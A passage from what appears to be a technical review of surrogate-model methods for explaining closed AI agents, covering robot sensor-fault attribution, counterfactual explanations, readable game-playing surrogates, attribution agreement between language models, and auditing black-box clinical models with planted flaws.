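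Smoothing methods usually don't produce an explicit second model, so Mehrpanah and colleagues measured how much each method changes the average fineness of detail in the map. For one ReLU network, plain gradients scored 0.390 (all scores are × 10⁻⁴). SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, lowered this to 0.286, and Grad-CAM lowered it to 0.293. Integrated gradients changed the plain-gradient score by only 0.007. A similar network with a smoother activation function scored 0.202 with plain gradients, with no such change to measure because the map explains the network itself.

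The measure can miss serious errors because two maps can be equally fine-grained but highlight different parts of an image. A surrogate that relied on the bowl instead of the cup might show almost no gap. An analyst can give the surrogate a smooth activation function, but only the developer can retrain the closed agent to be smooth, so a clean map from a smooth surrogate is no evidence that the agent is smooth.

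Suppose the roles in the sine example are reversed, so that the agent computes $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ and the surrogate computes $x$. When the reading rises by 0.1, the surrogate's output rises by 0.1, which is close to the agent's actual rise of 0.08 to 0.12. But when sensor noise shifts the reading by 0.001, the surrogate can understate the effect on the agent about ninefold. An analyst who can query the agent should test it with changes of the size in question.

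## Experiments on robots, games and recorded drivers

The Go2 study comes closest to testing a surrogate's attributions on a robot. Ziegler and colleagues corrupted one sensor at a time, so they knew which input was wrong and could check whether the attributions identified it. They built the surrogate without using the walking policy's weights, but they had those weights and so could compare the surrogate with a method that uses the policy's real gradients.

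### The surrogate for the walking robot

The policy is URMA, a network that controls several kinds of legged robot, and its weights stayed fixed throughout. For joint $j$, the surrogate predicts the target

$$u_j = u_{F,j}(\varphi, v) + \mathrm{clip}_{[-0.15,\,0.15]}\Big(b_j(\varphi, v) + \sum_i c_{ij}\Big).$$

Here $\varphi$ is the gait phase, which runs from 0 to 1 over a stride, and $v$ is the commanded speed. The first term is the regular gait, $b_j$ is a baseline correction, and $c_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$. The clip caps the total correction at 0.15 in either direction. Each contribution has the form

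$$c_{ij} = z_i\,\big[a_{ij} + a^{s}_{ij}\sin(2\pi\varphi) + a^{c}_{ij}\cos(2\pi\varphi)\big],$$

where $z_i$ is the reading in standard deviations from its average, and the coefficients depend on the commanded speed. The bracket is a weight that changes over the stride, so a tilt reading can matter more just before a foot lands than just after.

If phase and speed are fixed and the correction is below the cap, the bracketed term is the derivative of the joint target with respect to $z_i$, so the contribution is gradient times input. For a weight of 0.04 and a reading two standard deviations above average, the contribution is 0.08.

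If all the contributions add up to 0.20, the correction is capped at 0.15 and its derivative is zero, but the method still assigns the input 0.08. It therefore avoids the saturation problem of plain gradients. Phase is harder to handle because the surrogate restarts its stride whenever the front-left foot touches down. A faulty contact sensor on that foot can change the targets by shifting the whole gait, and the sensor's contribution does not include this effect.

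Ziegler and colleagues collected 64,000 observation-action pairs at four speeds. They then recorded the policy's actions for 32,000 more observations while control alternated between the policy and the surrogate, much as in DAgger. The procedure therefore requires querying the policy as well as recording it. They fitted the corrections by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. If two sensors always gave the same reading, ridge regression would split the weight equally between them, whichever one the policy used.

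### Finding and repairing a faulty sensor

To diagnose a fault, the method first learns the normal range of each correction and contribution at each of 20 points in the stride. It flags any correction more than two standard deviations from normal, then scores each sensor by how much the change in its contribution pushed the correction in that direction. Suppose a hip correction is usually 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and is now 0.07. If the gyroscope contributes 0.06 more than usual and a knee sensor 0.01 less, the gyroscope scores 0.06 and the knee sensor −0.01. The method adds up these scores over time and joints and selects the sensor with the highest total.

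Subtracting the normal contribution also makes the normal reading the baseline. At a fixed phase, the score is the gradient times the difference between the actual and normal readings. Integrated gradients with the same baseline would give the same result for the uncapped correction.

The repair step changes only the reading of the named sensor, and the original policy still chooses every action. If the sensor's reading normally varies a lot over the stride, the method replaces it with the normal value for the current phase of the stride. Otherwise, it estimates a constant error and subtracts it.

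The 37 faults included offsets, stuck readings, drift, dropouts and spikes. Ziegler and colleagues diagnosed each fault from 16 simulated walks. They then tested repairs for 20 of the faults in 32 new episodes per fault, or 640 per method. Half of the episodes for each fault included a sideways or forward shove. An episode counted as walking if the robot stayed up for 20 seconds and its average velocity was within 0.125 metres per second of the command in both horizontal directions.

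They compared the additive surrogate with several alternatives. One used boosted trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It had the same training data and gait model as the additive surrogate, and they used TreeSHAP to divide its predictions among the inputs. The table also includes results for two other four-legged robots, the Go1 and the ANYmal C, with 352 episodes per method on each robot.

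| Method of choosing the sensor | Faults identified on Go2 (of 37) | Go2 walks (of 640) | Go1 walks (of 352) | ANYmal C walks (of 352) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 259 | 197 | 162 |
| Additive surrogate | 27 | 429 | 305 | 265 |
| Boosted trees | 5 | 277 | 266 | 239 |
| Policy's real gradients | 33 | 408 | 319 | 283 |
| Unusual reading alone | 8 | 248 | – | – |
| True sensor supplied | 37 | 451 | – | – |

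### What the sensor faults reveal about attribution

The two surrogates predicted the Go2's fault-free actions almost equally well, with an $R^2$ of 0.9766 for the additive model and 0.9764 for the trees, but the additive model identified 27 faults and the trees only 5. Without repair, the robot walked in 259 episodes, and supplying the true sensor added 192. The additive surrogate achieved 170 of those gains and the trees 18, which was not clearly better than no repair. Comparing action fidelity alone would not have shown an analyst that the additive surrogate was more useful.

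The study does not establish why the trees failed. They may have failed because a tree's output stays constant beyond the last threshold it learned, so a reading far outside the normal range contributes no more than a slightly high one. But the trees helped considerably on the other two robots, where they would have had the same weakness, although those trees predicted actions directly and did not share the additive model's gait or inputs. Ziegler and colleagues also point out that the two Go2 surrogates flagged different corrections as abnormal, so the difference in attributions may not be the only cause.

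The comparison with real gradients is less clear. On the Go2, real gradients identified six more faults than the surrogate, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.11$), but repairs based on the surrogate produced 21 more walking episodes. The two counts could favor different methods because the first covers 37 faults and the second only 20. Real gradients did better on the Go1 and ANYmal C, with 602 walking episodes in total compared with 570 for the surrogates. The surrogates identified only 6 of 13 faults on the Go1 and 8 of 13 on the ANYmal C.

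The real-gradient method squares both the deviation and the gradient at every time step, while the surrogate method keeps their signs and uses only flagged corrections. A difference in results could come from the gradients or from the scoring rule, so these results do not measure how closely the surrogate's gradients match the policy's. Ziegler and colleagues could have compared the two sets of gradients at the same states, for example by cosine similarity, but they report no such comparison.

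Finding the broken sensor is also slightly different from finding the inputs that drive an action. If the policy ignored a broken sensor, a correct attribution would give that sensor no weight, and the test would count this as a miss. But the method that looked only for unusual readings identified just 8 faults, so the surrogate's weights must contain a good deal of information about what the policy responds to.

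The choice of faults probably makes the surrogate look more useful than it is. During development, Ziegler and colleagues selected 10 of the 22 main faults because the method had done well on them in preliminary tests. The repair tests included nine of these, and for those nine the share of episodes with walking rose from 32% to 76%. For the other 11 faults tested, it rose from 47% to 60%.

They also tested whether the method could detect a fault during a walk. The number of episodes in which the robot walked rose from 259 to 382, and the method raised no false alarms in 64 fault-free episodes. However, every fault was present from the first step, and 444 of the 454 alarms came at the earliest moment the rules allowed, about 5.5 seconds in. The detector also received information about whether the sensors were noisy, which it would have to infer on a real robot.

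All of this evidence comes from one policy in simulation. Each robot needed its own surrogate, and the simulator supplied the foot contacts used to learn what was normal. Ziegler and colleagues do not claim the surrogate reveals the policy's internal mechanism. They leave real hardware, robot arms and vision-language-action models for later work.

### Counterfactuals from a student's gradients

The Go2 study used a surrogate to trace a known fault. A surrogate can also suggest counterfactuals, which are changes that would have made the agent act differently. Anyone who can query the agent can test these suggestions. In *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on simulated highway driving, roundabouts and the Atari game Pong.

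The original agents, or teachers, saw stacks of four images, while the driving students received 24 numbers describing the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. This difference was deliberate, because changing an image along a network's gradient often adds faint noise that alters the action but means nothing to a person. With a student that takes vehicle positions as input, following the gradient moves a car, which a person can understand.

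From an original situation $\sigma$, the method searches for a new one, $\tilde\sigma$, that gives the desired action $\tilde a$. It uses the loss

$$\lambda\big(M^S(\tilde\sigma) - \tilde a\big)^2 + \mathrm{dist}(\sigma, \tilde\sigma),$$

where $M^S$ is the student. The first term rewards a change of action, and the second keeps the new situation close to the original. In one highway scene, the agent was speeding up, and the method searched for a situation in which it would change to the left lane. The answer was to move the car in front closer.

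In the last step, the method draws the altered situation as images, gives them to the teacher, and accepts the student's counterfactual only if the teacher switches to the action the student predicted. Samadi and colleagues call the share of counterfactuals accepted "validity". The table compares validity with the students' rewards, which varied with the training loss.

| Task and teacher's algorithm | Student's reward (% of teacher's) | Valid counterfactuals |
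|---|---|---|
| Highway, A2C | 96–97 | 97% |
| Highway, DQN | 92–94 | 87% |
| Highway, PPO | 99–102 | 97% |
| Roundabout, A2C | 97–99 | 68% |
| Roundabout, DQN | 89–94 | 61% |
| Roundabout, PPO | 83–95 | 87% |
| Pong, A2C | 79–96 | 76% |
| Pong, DQN | 29–109 | 89% |
| Pong, PPO | 92–93 | 92% |

Reward was a poor guide to whether the student's explanations applied to the teacher. On the roundabout, the A2C student earned at least 97% of its teacher's reward whichever loss it used, but nearly a third of its counterfactuals failed on the teacher. The PPO student earned less and had far fewer failures. The paper does not report how often students and teachers chose the same action in ordinary situations, so it is hard to say whether that would have been a better guide.

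This is close to what an explainer of a closed agent would want, because it takes gradients from a neural surrogate and tests the result on the teacher. But the validity test evaluates the whole change at once. Suppose a counterfactual moves the car ahead 10 metres closer and a car behind by 2 metres. The test would accept the explanation even if the first car alone changed the teacher's action. Returning each car to its original position in turn and querying the teacher again would separate the two effects.

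Validity also doesn't measure whether the student found the smallest change that would work on the teacher. When Samadi and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 0.1, which favours smaller changes, validity for the PPO highway agent fell from 97% to 22%. Some of these smaller changes may not have changed even the student's action, so the fall doesn't measure disagreement between student and teacher.

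Higher validity is not always better. A rival method that generates new images reached 99.8% validity for the DQN highway agent, compared with 87% for the student-based method. But it changed 99% of the pixels, while the student-based method changed under 2%. Redrawing almost the whole scene can change an agent's action without revealing much about what the agent responded to.

Samadi and colleagues also summarised the counterfactuals as driving rules by fitting a decision tree to them. Under one rule, the PPO agent moves right when the times to collision on the left, ahead and on the right are below 7.34, 5.96 and 9.64. An analyst might expect the agent to move right only when the time to collision on that side is long. The rule may reflect a real quirk of the agent or just a poor fit, and the paper does not report how often such rules match the agent's behaviour.

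One of the three training losses needed only the teacher's top choice, not its scores for every action. The DQN student trained with that loss earned 52% of its teacher's score in Pong, compared with 109% with the best loss. STACHE searches for counterfactuals on the agent itself, so it avoids losing information by training a student.

### Taxi drivers as the original agent

A person is a fully closed agent, with no weights to read and no way to repeat a decision exactly. *xGAIL* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied how taxi drivers look for their next passenger. The researchers used GAIL to train a model to imitate recorded drivers and then explained the model.

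xGAIL gives global explanations, which describe the nearby traffic conditions that lead a driver to choose a particular direction, and local explanations, which identify the factors that mattered in a single decision. For local explanations, it adapts RISE, which hides random parts of an input and records how the output changes. RISE only needs to query the imitation model, so the local explanations would work even without gradients.

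The taxi data can show whether the model goes in the same direction as the drivers, but not whether a driver would have turned elsewhere if the traffic to the north had been lighter. Only the model can be used to predict that, and the recordings contain no matching experiment on the driver to check the prediction against. Confounding is also a risk. If drivers head for the station when a train is due, and traffic there is always heavy at those times, a model whose only input is traffic could imitate them well and lead to an explanation that wrongly attributes their choice to traffic.

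Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames*, argue that xGAIL is tied to one problem and one kind of model, and that analysing a limited number of extracted frames may give a biased account of the whole policy. Their alternative, R2RISE, removes random parts of the demonstrations, trains a new imitator on what remains, and uses the imitator's return to score the parts that were kept. They tested it on two Atari games with imitators trained by behaviour cloning and by GAIL.

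R2RISE, however, identifies the demonstrations that most help a learner earn reward, not the inputs that led the original agent to act. If an agent repeatedly makes the same mistake, R2RISE may give recordings of that mistake low scores because a learner does better without them. Zheng and colleagues also hid on-screen indicators such as the score to prevent causal confusion. If the original agent relied on those indicators, hiding them would hide the cause of its actions.

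### Readable surrogates for game-playing agents

ProtoX is a readable surrogate for agents that take images as input. It explains an action by comparing the current scene with a small set of stored scenes, called prototypes. For example, a scene in which Mario faces a pipe may resemble prototypes of Mario jumping over a pipe or a hole. ProtoX adds up the weighted similarities for each action and chooses the action with the highest total. Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained it on 30,000 observation-action pairs from each of four agents, without running or querying the agents during training.

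On 10,000 test observations per game, ProtoX chose the same action as the agent 95% of the time in Pong, 96% in Seaquest, and 93% and 95% on two Super Mario levels. An ordinary neural network trained on the same data scored 95% to 99%, so the prototypes lowered accuracy by about three points on average. A decision-tree method, VIPER, scored 45% and 31% on the two Atari games, even though it received hand-extracted features instead of images.

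The agent often takes the same action in neighbouring frames, so these averages could hide failures at the moments that matter most. Ragodos and colleagues therefore tested ProtoX on observations from just after the agent changed its action. Agreement fell to 84% in Pong, 87% in Seaquest and 89% on one Mario level, but was 94% on the other Mario level. These results come from a single random seed. The paper doesn't report how well ProtoX plays, which is reasonable for a method whose stated aim is fidelity, but leaves its closed-loop fidelity unknown.

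One example shows how easily an analyst can mistake a property of the surrogate for one of the agent. Ragodos and colleagues trained a Mario agent that never jumped and always ran into the first enemy. ProtoX matched the fatal scene to an earlier scene of Mario running on open ground, and in a map, the sky appeared to account for the similarity. From this they concluded that the agent behaved badly because it looked only at the sky.

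The map does not support that conclusion, because it was made by covering parts of the prototype and measuring how ProtoX's similarity score changed. It therefore shows how ProtoX compares scenes. An agent that never jumps could be ignoring the sky just as easily as the enemy. Changing the sky and then the enemy in the agent's own input would test this more directly.

### When agreement and return diverge

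ReShap measures both agreement and return, and its results show why neither can stand in for the other. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to imitate agents in two Atari games and in LunarLander, where a small spacecraft has to land gently. For the DQN agent in LunarLander, the results were:

| Surrogate | Same action as the agent | Return (% of agent's) |
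|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Qian and colleagues treat return as the primary measure, which makes sense for someone who wants a readable controller. But both surrogates' returns are far enough from the agent's to show that neither behaves like the agent when in control, so an analyst should be cautious about using either to explain it.

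High agreement can also be trivial. The A2C agent in Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action at all 173,506 recorded steps, so the decision tree matched it perfectly by learning to always choose action 8. No input affects the tree's choice, and the recordings provide no evidence of whether the agent would respond to an unusual input.

Qian and colleagues measured agreement and return on the full trees, but the trees shown in the paper are cut to three levels so that people can read them. A reader who follows a short tree may therefore reach a different action than the full tree gives. Agreement should be measured on the version people will read.

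Another problem in the Atari games is that the trees split on 16 features produced by a neural network. A rule such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81" is short, but nobody can say what feature 13 means on the screen. LunarLander's rules are easier to understand because its inputs are physical quantities. Qian and colleagues also estimated how much each input contributed to the original agents' choices. Vertical speed mattered most for all three LunarLander agents, and it is also the first split in the PPO agent's tree. This is encouraging, but they did not use the estimates to score the surrogates, so there is no overall measure of how well the estimates and surrogates agree.

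*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) offers a readable surrogate with useful gradients for robots with continuous actions. It divides situations into regions and fits a linear rule in each. One surrogate, for a car that must climb out of a valley, has two rules. With position $x$ and velocity $v$ scaled between 0 and 1, the first sets the action to $0.8x + 0.4$ and the second to $0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9$. Under the first rule, the action's gradient with respect to velocity is zero, although velocity can still determine which rule applies.

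ORCAID samples new situations by adding independent noise to recorded ones, then queries the agent on them. The noise can separate sensors that always agree in ordinary recordings. But ORCAID deletes an input from a rule if doing so barely raises the error, so if two sensors remain nearly interchangeable in the sampled data, it could delete the one the agent uses.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measured action error and return separately on nine control tasks with at most 17 inputs and 6 action values. ORCAID usually had the lowest action error and a return at least as good as the other readable surrogates'. Its closest competitor, Cubist, had a somewhat higher return on the simulated half-cheetah, but the difference was within the uncertainty. Across the tasks, lower action error did not always bring a higher return, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute to drift. Neither measure compares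 the rules' coefficients with the agent's derivatives.

### Whether people can predict the agent

Researchers can also judge explanations by whether they help people understand an agent. Early studies mostly asked people for their opinions. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), 32 people compared explanations of a simulated medic and engineer in a search-and-rescue task. They preferred explanations that a language model wrote from a decision-tree surrogate to template-based ones, and they did not prefer human-written explanations to the language model's. The follow-up, *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), also showed participants the agent's later behaviour so that they could compare it with each explanation.

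In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked participants to predict an agent's actions as well as say which explanations they preferred. Their method uses DAgger to fit a decision tree to the agent, takes the tree's path for the current situation, and uses a language model to put that path into words. Participants predicted the agent's future actions more accurately with these explanations, and found them as helpful for this as explanations written by an expert.

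Correct predictions are better evidence for an explanation than preferences, since participants can like an explanation that is wrong. Zhang, Guo and colleagues report that laypeople struggled to spot facts the language model had invented. But a correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation is right about the cause. Suppose a delivery robot brakes because of its ultrasound sensor, but someone is told that it brakes because of its camera. If they believe this and the two sensors agree throughout the route, they will predict every stop correctly.

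The study's results show that GPT-4 can predict an agent's actions well and still misidentify its goal. The agents followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew their true goals. An expert checked 20 GPT-4 explanations for each kind of situation, and a separate test measured how well GPT-4 predicted the next action from the same kind of surrogate. When agents were exploring with a long-term goal, the explanations named the correct goal in only 25% of cases, but the predictions were right 95% of the time. An engineer heading east might be going to any of several rooms, and the next step would be the same for each of them.

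The opposite also happened. When agents prioritized rescue and had a short-term goal, every explanation named the correct strategy and goal, but only 40% of the predictions were right. GPT-4 did better without any information from the surrogate, getting 65% right. These figures come from small samples and from a language model instead of the human participants, but they show that a prediction score can't replace a check on the explanation.

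Some studies test understanding of the surrogate rather than the agent. Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and asked which action the tree would choose. Someone could answer every question correctly even if the tree imitated the agent poorly. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models to rate how interpretable their rules were and left a study with people for later. Neither test compares people's predictions with the original agent's actions.

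A more informative study would ask people to predict what the agent would do after a change to one input, and then make that change. In the braking example, participants who had read the wrong explanation would predict that covering the camera stops the robot from braking, but the robot would still brake.

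## Comparisons between models that were not embodied agents

None of the experiments on robots and games measured how closely a surrogate's attributions matched the agent's own over many decisions. Researchers have made that comparison for language models, because they can query these models thousands of times and some closed ones return log-probabilities. The results apply only partly to robots, because a language model that answers a question makes a single prediction, which doesn't affect what it reads next. The largest study also compared existing models that had not been trained to imitate one another.

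### Predictions and attributions in eleven language models

Chlenski and colleagues compared four Llama models, four Qwen models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main test was BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions that each come with a passage containing the answer. For each prompt $x$ they recorded the log-odds of answering "true",

$$\ell(x) = \ln P(\text{true}\mid x) - \ln P(\text{false}\mid x).$$

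They then removed one segment of the prompt at a time and defined that segment's attribution as the change:

$$\Delta\ell_i(x) = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without segment } i).$$

If the log-odds fall from 3 to 1 when a sentence disappears, that sentence has an attribution of 2.

Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation, $r^2$, between two models' log-odds over 3,270 prompts. Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between their attributions, pooled over all segments (27,516 when the segments are sentences). Squared correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a surrogate whose attributions were all ten times too large would still score 1. The table gives medians over pairs of models.

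| Median $r^2$ on BoolQ | Removing sentences | Removing words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attribution fidelity | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Agreement on attention | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| One model's attention against another's attributions | 0.002 | 0.002 |

When the team removed sentences, attribution fidelity was lower than prediction fidelity for all 55 pairs. The closest pair was Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, two versions of nearly the same model, which scored 0.956 on predictions and 0.826 on attributions. An outsider would more often pair an open model with one behind an interface. For pairs that matched one of the five models the team ran itself with one of the six it reached through interfaces, median fidelity was 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for attributions.

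Random variation explains very little of the disagreement. When the team ran every model five times, the noise was small enough that any pair could still have reached an attribution fidelity of at least 0.913. To measure how much two models could agree without reading the segments, the team shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same pair of model answers. The median fidelity after shuffling was 0.175. Most of that came from the question, since removing it pushes both models away from whatever they had answered. For passage sentences alone, shuffling reduced fidelity from 0.404 to 0.017. The models therefore share a good deal of evidence, but much less than their answers suggest.

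### Why agreement on attention says little

Attention weights record how much a language model draws on each part of its input when answering. Only someone with the model's weights can read them. The attention weights agreed closely across the five open models but were almost useless for predicting which sentences changed another model's answer.

The figure of 0.002 slightly understates how well attention matches attribution, because an attention weight can't be negative, while an attribution is negative when a sentence counts against "true". Compared with the absolute values of the attributions, average attention scored 0.199, and 0.136 for passage sentences alone. These scores are higher, but still far too low for attention to replace an intervention.

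Chlenski and colleagues also measured how removing a prompt segment changes the model's last internal layer before the answer. The size of that change agreed well between models (median $r^2$ of 0.843), but how far it pointed towards "true" or "false" did not (0.201). Much of the agreement on size was also trivial, because a segment's role and position in the prompt alone accounted for 0.681 of it. So if a surrogate and an agent both respond strongly when a camera image loses its left half, the analyst still has to check whether both steer the same way.

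### What happens when the answer is held fixed

Chlenski and colleagues found that much of the gap between predictions and attributions in the table arises because both models' log-odds depend on the correct answer. The gap therefore does not by itself show that models agree on answers for different reasons. Suppose two models both give log-odds of about +4 when the correct answer is "true" and −4 when it is "false", each with independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. If the two answers are equally common, the shared part has a variance of 16 and the noise a variance of 4. The correlation is then 16/20 = 0.8, so prediction fidelity is 0.64, even though the two models' log-odds are uncorrelated among questions with the same answer. This effect does not raise attribution fidelity, because subtracting one log-odds from another for the same question cancels the +4 or −4.

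The team therefore repeated the analysis separately for questions whose correct answer was "true" and those whose answer was "false".

| Prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

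The gap nearly closes when the answer is fixed, and it reverses when both models are also right. The reversal is partly due to selection, because keeping only prompts that both models get right removes all the log-odds on the wrong side of zero, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation. Chlenski and colleagues treat the comparison on those prompts as a diagnostic to report alongside the main result.

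These results weaken the claim that models agree on answers more than on reasons, because prediction fidelity has fallen. They don't make a surrogate's attributions more reliable for identifying which sentence mattered to the target. Attribution fidelity stays between about 0.43 and 0.56 however the prompts are divided, so close to half of the variation in the target's attributions remains unexplained.

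The same inflation probably affects robots. Much of the variation in the Go2's joint targets comes from the regular rhythm of its stride, and any surrogate that learns the rhythm will score a high $R^2$. A stricter test would compare actions at the same point in the stride and the same commanded speed, so that the only variation left comes from corrections to the gait.

### When an open model finds the sentence that mattered

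A median also hides large differences between individual prompts. In a case study, Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o, to guess which sentence in a passage most influenced GPT-4o's answer. They ranked the prompts by how strongly a single segment supported Qwen's answer. In the top third, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing by word overlap. In the other two-thirds, Qwen was right only 47% of the time, which makes about 59% overall.

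The pattern held for other models. With Qwen as the surrogate for six different targets, the rate was 76% to 86% for prompts with strong support and 43% to 53% for the rest. With Llama 3.1-8B as the surrogate, the ranges were 70% to 84% and 42% to 48%.

Ranking prompts by the surrogate's confidence, measured as the size of its log-odds, did not raise the success rate for any of the twelve pairs of models. If this is also true of agents, an analyst should trust a surrogate's attribution more when one input clearly dominates it, but not merely because the surrogate strongly prefers its action. Even in the favourable cases, however, the advantage over word overlap was only 19 percentage points, so any such test should include a simple baseline. For a navigation agent, the baseline might be the object that the instruction names.

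### What these comparisons leave open for a trained surrogate

A surrogate trained by imitation could have higher or lower attribution fidelity than the medians for these models. If it were trained on the target's answers, including answers to prompts with pieces missing, it would learn directly from the changes that the test measures. But Qwen and GPT-4o both learned from vast amounts of human writing, which may lead them to rely on similar evidence without any imitation. A network trained from scratch on a few hours of one robot's behaviour would lack this shared background.

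Fidelity also depends on the kind of intervention. Another test replaced the general instructions at the start of 400 prompts, which ask whether one statement follows from another, and kept the task content the same. Under ten alternative sets of instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed on log-odds with an average $r^2$ of 0.840, but the changes in log-odds caused by the new instructions agreed at only 0.095. A surrogate might likewise predict a robot's response to an object disappearing but not its response to a reworded command. Removing a whole sentence is also a much larger change than the tiny ones a gradient describes, so even a high score would not validate gradients.

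The hosted models' closed interfaces returned log-probabilities for only the 19 most likely tokens. When such a model is almost certain that the answer is "true", "false" can be missing from the list, so the log-odds cannot be computed. For pairs that included GPT-4.1, this removed a median of a quarter of the segments, specifically those on which a hosted model was most confident. Closed models can also change during a study. Two recent runs of GPT-4o gave attributions with a correlation of 0.953, but the correlation with a run about two months older was 0.891. An explanation of a closed agent should therefore record when the analyst collected the data.

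### A differentiable surrogate of a closed grader

A physics-education study came closer to the procedure someone would use to explain a closed agent. In *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant*, Zammel, Soares and colleagues (2026) examined a system built on GPT-5.1 that awards points to images of motion graphs. They produced about 1,200 distorted graphs for four exercises and recorded the system's scores. In an exploratory analysis, they used these image-score pairs to train a surrogate whose gradients they could compute. The surrogate was ResNet-50, a standard image network, with a linear output layer that predicted the share of points awarded. They trained only the network's last block of layers and the output layer.

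On 60 held-out images, the surrogate's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the grader's scores and a rank correlation of 0.36. The typical error was 0.193 on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 0.28 corresponds to an $r^2$ of about 0.08, so even after the best linear rescaling the predictions would account for only 8% of the variation in scores, and predicting the average score every time would work nearly as well.

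One likely reason is that the grader also received the exercise, the marking scheme and a hint about how to read the graph, which the surrogate did not. A straight rising line deserves full marks in the exercise that asks for a position that always increases, but only 3 points out of 10 in the exercise that asks for a car that drives forward, stops and reverses. A model can't predict the correct score from the line alone. A surrogate for a robot that follows spoken instructions would have the same difficulty if the analyst trained it only on camera images.

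Zammel and colleagues computed attribution maps for the ResNet-50 surrogate with integrated gradients, averaged over noisy copies of each image. The maps highlighted parts of the plotted curve, but also the frame of the graph and stray marks. The team explicitly declines to treat this as evidence that the grader uses irrelevant details, and warns that even a close match in scores would not show that the surrogate and the grader depend on the same features. The match here was so poor that the maps are not much use even as hypotheses about the grader, and the stray marks may matter only to the surrogate.

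This is one small auxiliary analysis, and its failure doesn't show that the approach can't work. But a map can look plausible even when the surrogate has learned very little, so an analyst should decide how good the fit must be before looking at any maps.

### Planting a known answer

The grader study had no way to tell whether a map was right, because nobody knew what the grader relied on. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, avoided this problem by building the answer into the models. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial, using 25 facts about each patient to predict death or disability. From each they made three altered copies with one planted flaw apiece, which gave 32 models in all. If $f(x)$ is the original model's log-odds for patient $x$, the altered model returns $f(x) + \delta(x)$, where $\delta$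 takes one of three forms:

- For a subgroup flaw, $\delta = -1$ for patients who meet two or three conditions, so the model underestimates their risk.
- For a reversed risk factor, $\delta(x) = -2\big(f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}})\big)$, where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same patient with that factor set to a reference value.
- For an implausible step, $\delta$ is +1 or −1 whenever age, blood pressure or time since the stroke exceeds a cut-off.

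A gradient should reveal a reversed risk factor. The altered model returns $2f(x_{\text{ref}}) - f(x)$, and $x_{\text{ref}}$ doesn't depend on the patient's value for that factor, so the derivative with respect to the factor is minus the original one. If each extra year of age used to add 0.05 to the log-odds, it now subtracts 0.05. But exact gradients and integrated gradients would both miss a jump in risk at age 70, as they would miss the thresholds in a decision tree. Changing a patient's age from 69 to 71 would reveal the jump.

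The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, which could query each model's predictions but not see its weights. It was not told that some models contained planted flaws. It examined each of the 32 models three times, each time writing a surrogate made of linear terms, terms that start to rise at a threshold, and products of two inputs. On patients from a later period of the trial, these surrogates reproduced the models' log-odds with an average $R^2$ of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a simpler surrogate that an analyst had fitted. They were least accurate for neural networks, at 0.941. They were also longer than the analyst's, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42.

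GPT-6 Astra reported the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on altered models, and all three misses were on the same model. A script that Liu and Yang wrote specifically for the three kinds of flaw found all 24 planted flaws. But GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that the researchers had fixed in advance, though they had expected at most 10% to fail. In a later analysis, most of the failures turned out to describe real but small steps, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

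High surrogate accuracy would not have guaranteed the successes either. Suppose a model's log-odds have a variance of 2, and a planted flaw lowers them by 1 for a tenth of patients. The flaw contributes a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. A surrogate that reproduces everything except the flaw still has an $R^2$ of about 0.955, above the study's threshold of 0.95.

The design could work for embodied agents too. A researcher could take an open walking policy, add a small known response to one foot sensor, hide the weights, and test whether a surrogate's gradients identify that sensor. Unlike the Go2 study's broken sensors, which the policy might have ignored, a planted response is certain to affect the policy's actions. The response must be small enough for the robot to keep walking, and a simple added term may be easier to find than a dependence spread across a whole network. The clinical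 models also had only 25 inputs and no feedback from one prediction to the next.

### Four levels of testing for agents that act repeatedly

Language-model agents that act repeatedly do have such feedback. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 of them on a simulated circle. At each step, each agent reads a text description of the others' positions relative to its own, then moves forward, stays or moves back. A run of 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to the language model, so they tried to replace these calls with a surrogate that predicts the probabilities of the three actions from a list of numbers. They fitted one surrogate for each of three ways of describing the positions: a short numerical summary, and two tables that listed the same figures under different labels.

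They evaluated the surrogates at four levels:

1. Stability: whether the language model responds in the same way when the same situation is measured again in a separate batch of queries.
2. Held-out prediction: whether the surrogate predicts responses to artificial situations that were not in its training data.
3. Closed-loop support: whether the training data include situations like those that the agents create for themselves, and whether the language model responded consistently in those similar situations.
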